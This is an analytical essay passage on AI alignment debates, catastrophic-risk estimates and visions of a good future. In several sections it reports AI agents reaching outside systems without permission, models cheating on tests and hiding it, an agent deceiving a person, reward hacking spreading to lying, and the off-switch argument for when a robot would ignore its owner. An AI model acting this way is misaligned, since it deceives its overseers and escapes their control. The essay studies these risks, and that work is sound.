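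The evolutionary analogy is the weakest part of the argument. Natural selection had no plan and never checked what people had come to want, whereas AI developers can test a model, look for unwanted behaviour and train it again. Dog breeding may be a closer comparison, since breeders selected for tameness and largely got it. (Dogs, admittedly, never became more intelligent than their breeders.)

In a 2022 essay, *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepted that people may have to succeed on the first attempt that really matters. But he thought Yudkowsky confused this with a different claim, that people can learn nothing useful about alignment beforehand. He argued that weaker systems also cheat and deceive, and that researchers can study them without risking everyone's lives.

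The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, works on how to make that learning carry over. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025), which draws on a longer essay, separates safe situations, where a system could not take control even if it tried, from dangerous ones, where it could. Developers would first get a system to follow instructions reliably in safe situations. They would then check that it was not pretending, and study how well good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training.

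The main question is whether a machine that behaves well in tests would still behave well once it could overpower humanity. Normally, 300 tests without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the real case resembles the tests, but no test can give a machine a real chance to overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but they do not show that good behaviour would fail to carry over, and their near-certainty of disaster depends on that claim.

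### Rival remedies

Russell thinks the basic mistake is to give a machine a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues had worked out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that this uncertainty gives a robot a reason to let its owner switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it announces the plan and leaves the off switch within reach, the owner will permit the good action and prevent the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

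That reason weakens if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly with probability *q*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*q*, and the robot does better to ignore the owner once *q* passes 0.4. The reason also weakens as the robot learns. Yudkowsky has objected that a superintelligence would eventually learn all it could about human preferences and would then have no reason to defer. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, showed in 2017 that a robot that starts with a mistaken model of those preferences may resist its owner for the same reason. In practice, nobody knows how to give a large neural network Russell's objective.

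Bengio would prefer not to build agents until people know how to make them safe. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions and gives each answer a probability. Bengio suggests using it as a check on other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the agent could proceed only if the estimate was below a set limit.

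The main objection is that a good predictor is close to being an agent. Anyone who repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve some goal, and then carries out the answers, has built an agent. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to sell systems that act. Even as a check on another agent's actions, a Scientist AI would need very strict limits on the risk it allows. If it allows each action up to a one-in-a-million risk of serious harm, an agent that takes a million actions a day could cause one such harm a day on average.

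Hinton doubts that people could keep a more intelligent machine under control by force or supervision. Field reports that he compared this to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, because the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. A machine that cared about people in this way would not want to lose the instinct, much as most mothers would refuse a pill that stopped them loving their children. Its tendency to preserve its goals, which Bostrom listed as a danger, would then benefit people.

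Hinton admitted that he did not know how to give a machine maternal instincts. These instincts can also misfire in animals. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed her own young out of the nest, because her instinct responds to a chick's signals whether or not the chick is hers. A machine could similarly become attached to something that merely coincided with human welfare during training. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing, in which humans are like babies and have little agency, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

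LeCun responded that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own. He would build the safeguards into the world-model system he is developing at AMI Labs, the subject of Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). Training only makes a language model's bad answers less likely. LeCun's system would search for a plan that achieves its task and satisfies fixed guardrails, and it could not carry out a plan that broke them. He thinks of these guardrails as the machine's equivalent of instincts. A household robot, for example, might have a rule against swinging its arm while it holds a knife and people are nearby.

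This is a real advantage over hoping that training has taught the system the right habits. But the system has to predict correctly that a plan would break a rule, and somebody has to write rules that cover what matters. A rule against gaining undue influence over a government is harder to write than a rule about knives. A powerful planner would also search an enormous number of plans and might choose one that followed the wording of every rule but defeated its purpose, as the racing boat did with its targets.

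None of these remedies has worked on a system anywhere near superintelligence. Christiano told Patel that better grading would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He put his own research centre's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit. He hopes that AI systems themselves will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, which means relying on machines that people have not yet learned to align.

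### How people read the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had reached outside systems without permission. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* reports that Anthropic attributed its cases to a misunderstanding with its testing partner about internet access. Bengio called the OpenAI case a "wake-up call" and said controlled tests had for months shown AI agents cheating and deceiving.

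Christiano spent much of his first Hinton Lecture, in November 2026, on how training could produce such behaviour. As MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) summarises the argument, developers give a model tasks, score the results and keep the versions that score highest. If the grader misses some cheating, the process rewards it just as it rewards honest work. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) compares a model that cheats to a pupil who gets the test answers instead of learning the material. Christiano helped invent training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he now thinks this method has the same weakness, because people can only reward what looks good to them.

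Punishing the cheating that graders catch may not help. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a successful cheat and loses 4 for one the grader detects. If the grader detects half of them, cheating earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.5 points on average, and training discourages it. If the model hides its cheating so well that the grader detects only one in ten, cheating earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points on average, and training encourages it. An honest solution would still earn the full point, so the incentive to cheat is greatest on tasks the model cannot solve honestly.

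Christiano worries about what would happen if much more capable systems failed in the same way. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his view that such systems might come to see people as their biggest obstacle, and would prefer people to be distracted or fewer of them to be paying attention. Christiano and Wiblin, in the published lectures, say that the OpenAI incident followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the AI did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. However, Christiano described a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to deceive a person who stood in its way.

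Rewarding a model for high scores does not necessarily make high scores its goal. Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever habits produced it, and the host of Hear This Idea raises the same objection in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Christiano's explanation of the incidents mostly holds despite this objection, because a habit of cheating is enough to cause them. The objection weakens his extrapolation more, because habits rewarded in training may not amount to a plan for removing human control, though a more capable system might connect them into one.

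LeCun attributes the incidents entirely to poor engineering and considers them completely preventable. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what their developers had asked and that the isolated test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". At a press conference in Seoul later that month, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

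Others share his emphasis. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Alan Woodward says the agent had not gone rogue, because it cheated to do what its developers had asked. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, goes further in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'*. She rejects talk of what the software wanted and treats deceptive behaviour as evidence about the developer's testing and safeguards. She worries that companies will present a foreseeable result of their own decisions as an unavoidable property of the technology.

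Dignum is right about responsibility, but that does not settle what caused the behaviour. A company can be to blame both for a weak barrier and for training a system that looks for ways through it. Woodward's description of an agent that completed its task by cheating fits Christiano's and LeCun's accounts equally well. Nearly everyone agrees that the barriers failed, but they disagree about whether better barriers and clearer instructions would be enough. Experiments can help answer that question.

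The AI company Goodfire gave models maths puzzles along with a file of answers that they were told not to open, and ordinary training taught the models to look almost every time, according to Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. The result favours Christiano, because a clear prohibition should have stopped the models if agents only do what people ask. But Goodfire also says it sharply reduced the cheating by monitoring signals inside the model and penalising it for how it reached an answer. If the method still works on the largest models, which are about 300 times the size of Goodfire's, the problem would look much more like one that engineers can fix. Christiano's warning about concealment would again be right if large models learn to cheat without producing those signals.

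Researchers can also check whether cheating spreads to unrelated behaviour, which a leaky test environment gives no reason to expect. Fox News' *When AI cheats* describes Anthropic research in which a model that had learned to cheat on its training puzzles also lied, hid its intentions and told a user that drinking a little bleach was not very dangerous. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly did not pick up the other bad behaviour. What a model learns from cheating therefore seems to depend partly on whether it has learned to regard the cheating as wrong.

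The most useful evidence would come from repeating the same tests on successive models, with the barriers unchanged, and counting attempted escapes as well as successful ones. If LeCun is right, attempts should become rare once developers write better instructions and fix faulty scoring, whereas if Christiano is right, more capable models should keep trying and should hide their attempts better when they believe nobody is watching. Counting only successful escapes would not distinguish between these views, because a strong enough barrier would prevent escape in either case.

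## How likely a catastrophe is, and what the percentages mean

Some of the people who disagree about alignment have estimated the probability of a catastrophe. They call this probability P(doom), a term that readers of the website LessWrong were using by 2009 and that newspapers began using in 2023.

"Doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) ranks degrees of loss of control by how many people an event affects and how badly, and by how hard it is to stop. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was mild by both measures, since nobody died and people regained control.

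A condition attached to a figure can matter just as much. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% over the next hundred years. He explained in an interview that he saw a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century and, if that happened, a 20% chance that people would lose control of their future. His estimate is therefore about 10%, or 20% if the question assumes that such AI is built.

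### What individual thinkers have said

| Person | Date | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | March 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | None; allows for efforts to prevent it | About 10% |
| Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | Mostly within 10 years of powerful AI | None; allows for efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| Hinton | December 2024 | Human extinction caused by AI | 30 years | None | 10–20% |
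| Yudkowsky | September 2025 | Everyone dies | After anyone builds superintelligence | Methods like today's | Near-certain; no percentage |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | None; allows for efforts to prevent it | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
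| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | 3 years | Developers build AI as fast as possible | About 50% |

The table omits several of the best-known estimates because they don't specify a time period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Amodei said in 2025 there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and that Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) gives Amodei's range as 10 to 25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe. That category includes more than extinction, so his estimate is not directly comparable with Hinton's.

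The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability at 99.99%, also without specifying a time period. He has compared a superintelligence that stays safe forever to a perpetual-motion machine. Over a long enough time, even a small yearly risk adds up to near certainty. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 1% a year, the cumulative chance is about 10% after ten years and more than 99% after five hundred. Someone could therefore agree with Hinton about the next decade and with Yampolskiy about the distant future.

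Bengio told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that he saw roughly a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. He based this partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so he presumably expected some such attacks to fail. Unlike an estimate of AI takeover, his figure includes deliberate human misuse.

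At the low end, LeCun said in 2024 that the risk was below 0.01% and smaller than the risk of an asteroid wiping people out. Those are very different claims, since Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million over a century, a hundredth of 0.01%. More recently LeCun has called any estimate a wild guess and said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. His numbers probably mean only that he thinks the risk is too small to worry about. Marcus also thinks extinction unlikely, because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet, but he is much more worried about lesser catastrophes.

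Hinton has given similar percentages for different events and time periods. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) reports that in December 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years. A year later he gave CNN the same range for AI taking over the world, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI warns software engineering jobs may shrink sharply by 2026*. The two estimates describe the same event only if every takeover would kill everyone. The 10% he accepted in September 2026 was for a single decade, which at a constant rate would amount to 27% over thirty years.

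Hinton's September figure also came partly from someone else. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had just written that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) shows that a BBC presenter put that number to Hinton, who replied that nobody knew how to estimate it but that 10% seemed reasonable. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) fairly presented this as an expert backing the warning, but his answer is not a second independent estimate.

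In June 2024 Hinton told an audience at METR that his own impression was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10 to 20% to allow for the views of people who disagreed with him. Averaging his public figure with LeCun's therefore counts the sceptics' views twice.

### Christiano's changing estimates

Christiano has published more separate figures than almost anyone else, so his figures show how much one person's estimates can depend on the definition used. By "takeover", he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Christiano and Wiblin).

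In April 2023 he gave a 22% chance of AI takeover. Systems built by people accounted for 15 percentage points of that, and later systems built by those AIs accounted for 7. He also gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points of that, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, accounted for 9.

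Christiano's broadest figure was a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within the same ten years. It combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. A journalist could have reported his P(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% without misquoting him. He warned that his answer to the same question might be 33% one day and 66% another, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

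In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026), Christiano put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. He therefore expected the risk to grow, since a constant 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years. His figures imply an average of nearly 6% a year in the second and third years.

On a podcast in November he said the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treats this as an estimate of about 10%, but his wording was less precise. His September figure of 4% was already closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%, so this remark alone doesn't show that he had changed his mind. But he had new reasons for alarm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul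 Christiano*, quotes him as naming two large updates in two months, one from AI's results in mathematics and computer science and the other from the evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

Christiano also said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. If half of those cases led to a takeover, the risk would be about 17%. That fits his remark that racing ahead without precautions would make the risk significantly more than 10%.

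Christiano's even odds come from the first of his Toronto lectures, where he said that developing AI as quickly and easily as possible would make takeover "something like a coin flip". He had been discussing the next three years, and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) attaches that period to the figure. Other coverage dropped both the three-year period and the condition about how AI is developed. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opens by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds available over the next year or so. Further down, the article quotes an actual one-year figure, "maybe 20 percent", but for a wider event, in which AI misalignment stops people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage.

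In 2023, Christiano had already told a reader that the risk from systems that people build was about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid takeover, compared with 15% overall. The conditions for the coin flip are not quite the same, but his view of how a careless attempt would end seems to have changed little. He now expects that attempt much sooner than he did in 2023, when he gave only a 15% chance of very advanced AI by 2030.

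### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith tried to replace a single overall judgement with separate estimates for a series of steps leading to catastrophe. He estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. His *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, posted in 2021 when he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power.

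| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People are able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
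| 5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the probability of each step can produce a rise that large. Adding ten percentage points to each, with the last capped at 100%, raises the product to nearly 13%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. Few people could say whether they are 40% or 50% confident that alignment is hard, but differences of this size at every step can change the result eightfold.

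Yudkowsky objects to this kind of calculation, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. A writer can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough steps and giving none of them a probability near 100%. The mistake is usually to forget that the earlier steps, if they happened, would be evidence about the later ones. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, steps 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 70%, 90% and 70%, and if it is easy, 10%, 40% and 10%. The averages are Carlsmith's 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to about 10%. But the chance that all three steps happen is 44% if alignment is hard and 0.4% if it is easy, which averages 22%. With the other steps unchanged, the total rises from 5% to 11%.

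The averages go wrong because step 3, if it happens, is strong evidence of living in the hard world, which makes the later steps more likely too. Carlsmith did ask for the probability of each step given the earlier ones, so his arithmetic is right if he managed to think that way throughout, which is difficult. Soares gave nearly all of the same six steps high probabilities and got an overall probability above 75%.

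Multiplication can also bias the estimated chance of catastrophe upwards. If survival required six separate things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be only 26%. A reviewer of Carlsmith's draft thought his total was already much too high, arguing that a power-seeking system would not emerge in isolation and would be easier to correct than Carlsmith supposed. The calculation is most useful for showing where two people disagree. Soares and this reviewer disagree mainly about steps 3 to 5, so they could debate those steps instead of the figures 5% and 75%.

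Published figures may also influence later ones. A commenter on the draft worried that low numbers anchor later readers, and cited a 2017 summary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that put the risk of a severe catastrophe within a century at 1 to 10%. Hubinger's 10% could now anchor readers in the same way.

### Surveys and the 2022 tournament

In its surveys, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters related questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. FRI counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

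| Group | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 12% |
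| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2.13% |

Answers to the 2023 survey varied widely. The mean for the question in the table was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

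Changing the question's wording produced inconsistent answers. When AI Impacts asked about future AI advances in general, with no deadline, the median was again 5%. When it asked other respondents about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Naming a cause presumably made the disaster easier to imagine. Wording had also shifted the researchers' forecasts of dates.

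Participants in the tournament had far more time to think, spending months forecasting alone and then in teams. FRI offered prizes for persuasive arguments. Because no one can collect a prize after human extinction, it also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. The AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction still differed by nearly a factor of eight at the end, and debate hardly changed either group's estimates.

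The experts' forecasts have since gained some support, because they came closer than the superforecasters' on the mathematical olympiad. But forecasting olympiad results is very different from forecasting extinction. When FRI checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no clear relationship between people's accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. The tournament may also have attracted the more worried experts, since taking part meant spending months on existential risk.

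### What the figures can support

The percentages people give for an AI takeover express how strongly they believe it will happen. An insurer can check a claim that 1% of houses in a district flood each year against decades of records. No such records exist for an AI takeover, and Hinton has told CNN that anyone who gives a probability for one is "really just making a wild guess". The percentages are still useful because they are more precise than a phrase like "a serious risk", which could mean almost anything. Someone who says "10%" rules out both "this is nearly certain" and "this isn't worth thinking about".

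Axios compares a 10% P(doom) to a head of safety at Boeing telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It adds that inside a lab the same number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Such a guess can double after a month of surprising news, while a failure rate based on thousands of flights barely changes after one more. But a guess may be too low as easily as too high, so its uncertainty gives a passenger no reason to treat the risk as zero.

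People can agree that the risk deserves attention without agreeing on a number. With 8.2 billion people alive, even the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to an expected 31 million deaths. The disagreement matters more when precautions have serious downsides. Suppose a slowdown would halve the risk of extinction but delay medical advances that would have saved 50 million people. On the AI experts' 3%, halving the risk saves an expected 123 million of the people now alive, so the slowdown is worth it. On the superforecasters' figure, it saves only about 16 million, fewer than the delay would lose. No one knows the risk well enough to settle such a choice by arithmetic, and how much a slowdown would help is at least as uncertain.

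Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose that in November 2026 someone found a 10% and a 1% risk of takeover within a year equally credible. If the year passes without a takeover, they should still give the 10% estimate a 48% chance of having been right. Predictions about what comes before a takeover are more informative. Christiano, for example, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. If a rival had said 5% and no superintelligence appeared, someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should drop to about 41% confidence in Christiano's. But he assumed that the industry would not slow down, and if it does, we will learn very little from the year about who was right.

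## What a good outcome would be, and for whom

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error, agrees with Yudkowsky that machines far more intelligent than people would end up with most of the power. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building such machines, while Sutton thinks people should welcome them as successors. They disagree both about facts, such as whether the machines would kill everyone, and about what sort of future is worth wanting.

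Most hopeful accounts of superintelligence describe one of four futures: people merge with the machines, machines inherit civilisation from people, machines solve every practical problem and leave people to look for a purpose, or people stay in charge and enjoy the benefits.

### Merging with machines

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that from around 2030, medicine will each year add at least a year to the life expectancy of people who look after themselves. Tiny robots in the blood would repair their organs, and other robots would link their brains to the cloud. People could eventually back up their memories as they now back up files. He most values the individual's freedom from biological limits, above all from death.

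The strongest objection is that the individual might not survive the process. Suppose a clinic scans your brain and builds an exact electronic copy while you sit in the chair. Kurzweil agreed in 2005 that the copy would be someone else, since you would still be there. But he thought you would survive if the clinic replaced your neurons with electronic parts a few at a time, because your body already replaces much of its own material. The two procedures could produce the same machine, so it is hard to say why you would survive only one of them. The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in *Artificial You* (2019) that merging with AI could amount to suicide. If she is right, nobody would notice the death, because the machine would sincerely report feeling fine. Her objection is much weaker against implants that leave most of the brain alone.

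### Machines as heirs

If de Garis is right that a hybrid would end up almost entirely machine, merger would have much the same result as succession. Moravec welcomed succession in *Mind Children*, where he expected robots to learn from people, as children do, and then outgrow them. Schmidhuber sees humanity as a stepping stone to greater complexity. He expects AI systems to move into space, where most of the matter and energy is, and to take little interest in people.

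In 2025, Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument for succession. No single body can decide for all of humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain the most resources and power. If every step is true, it follows only that succession will happen. To conclude that it would be good, one must also believe that intelligence and creativity matter equally whoever has them, and that favouring one's own species is therefore a prejudice.

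Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that she has overheard people in San Francisco say that humanity could acceptably disappear if something better replaced it. She thinks few people hold this view. But she also quotes Musk, who first took up AI to oppose similar ideas held by Google's co-founder Larry Page, as calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.)

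The main problem with this picture is that more intelligent heirs aren't necessarily worthy ones. The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine whose only goal is making paperclips could inherit the Earth. The heirs might also have no experiences. In 2014, Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels in which nobody was conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Moravec's comparison with parenthood also works against him, because parents who are proud to see their children outgrow them don't usually expect to be killed as a result.

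### A world with nothing left to fix

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that people survive, govern themselves wisely and have machines that can do anything physically possible. He distinguishes two ways people could then become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and people turn to hobbies, families and self-improvement. In deep redundancy, most of those activities lose their point too. People have no practical reason to exercise if a pill makes them just as fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into their brains. They could also avoid boredom by adjusting their own moods.

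He lists five things that could still make such a life good: pleasure, rich experience, activities people do for their own sake, artificial purposes, and ties to other people and to traditions. A golfer who wants to finish a round in 70 strokes has an artificial purpose, and a machine cannot achieve it for her by placing the ball in every hole. Ties to others create tasks that nobody can delegate. If a girl wants her father at her concert, for example, he cannot send a robot in his place, even one that would be more attentive.

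In this picture, the quality of people's lives matters more than their usefulness, but many people would find life hollow if they were not useful. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who asked Claude to improve the fastest computer-assisted run through the game *Pokémon Blue*. The friend had never run the game, but had a world record within a couple of days. Banning AI would protect the contest, as banning motors protects cycling, but it would not restore the feeling that the result needs human effort. Bostrom accepts that some kinds of purpose would shrink, but that is a weak reason to prefer the world as it is, just as giving oncologists work would be a weak reason to preserve cancer.

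### What people would want if they knew more

People who want different futures could try to let a superintelligence decide without letting it follow its own preferences. Yudkowsky proposed this in a 2004 paper, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his simplest example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. You choose box A because you think the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense you want box B, and a helpful machine that knew where the diamond was would give you that box.

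Yudkowsky extended this idea to all of humanity. The machine would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where those improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. He wanted to stop programmers from fixing their own morality in place forever, as the ancient Athenians would have done with slavery if they had built a machine to enforce their values.

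Nobody knows whether people's wishes would agree after all that reflection, or how much agreement should be enough. It is also odd for a machine to overrule what everyone now says because they would say something else if they were wiser. But Yudkowsky set the idea aside as a first goal because, as he argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, it is far too complicated to get right on a first attempt. If its makers had made a mistake, a machine that acted on humanity's behalf without waiting for permission would not let them correct it. He thought a first system should have a limited task and accept correction from people, though he had no method for building that either. His objection was to starting with the proposal, so he could still want something like it eventually.

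### Staying in charge

Amodei and Altman describe a future in which people still make the decisions. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that makes 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He thinks it could prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He hopes poor countries' economies could grow by 20% a year. In his scenario, democracies would lead AI's development, and AI would help citizens find common ground.

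In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman stresses how familiar life would feel. He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, while people still love their families and swim in lakes. He also expects new jobs, and points out that many of today's jobs would look fake to a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago. His plan is to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country controls too much of it.

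In both essays, a good outcome includes both human welfare and self-government. The strongest objection is that abundance could undermine self-government. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), arguing that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and spread it. As AI takes over each role, these institutions lose a reason to serve people's interests, even if no AI ever rebels.

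Suppose a government raises half its revenue from wages and half from businesses. If wages stay level while automated businesses grow by 20% a year, then after 20 years wages supply about 2.5% of the revenue. No worker is poorer, but the government could lose all their taxes with little effect on its budget. Some states funded by oil already depend little on their citizens' taxes, and many of them give citizens little say in how they are governed.

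The losses in different areas would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could lobby for laws that suited them, and AI-made media could make those laws popular. Competition would discourage anyone from stopping. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* that military commanders, for instance, may delegate decisions to AI because they fear losing to less hesitant rivals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence this way, which would be an existential catastrophe, and might eventually lose the resources they need to live.

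The argument shows that aligning each AI system with its owner is not enough, because competition between owners can still produce a result none of them wants. The claim that this would be irreversible is less convincing. If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, people might see the problem coming and organise against it. Pensioners in rich democracies also do little paid work, yet they have great political influence because they vote. But pensioners depend on younger people who expect to be old one day, and machines have no such reason to keep the arrangement going.

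### The dispute over handing power to AI

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines increasingly run companies and governments. He said people shared this view because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). On 18 November he published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), presenting it as his own opinion and not OpenAI's. Like Kulveit and his co-authors, he worries that competition could end human primacy without any revolt.

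Some people would deliberately hand power to AI, a position that critics call "handoverism". Teslo understands the blogger Scott Alexander to want people first to become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, and then to ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. This goes further than Yudkowsky's proposal, because the AI would follow its own judgement rather than an estimate of humanity's. Teslo doubts that anyone could verify that the AI was benevolent, and asks when most of humanity would have consented.

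Supporters of handing decisions to AI often cite self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that the same reasoning applies to anything else AI does better. However, there is no agreed measure of good government comparable to deaths per mile, which everyone wants to reduce. Disputes over how to divide a country's wealth are about aims as well as skill.

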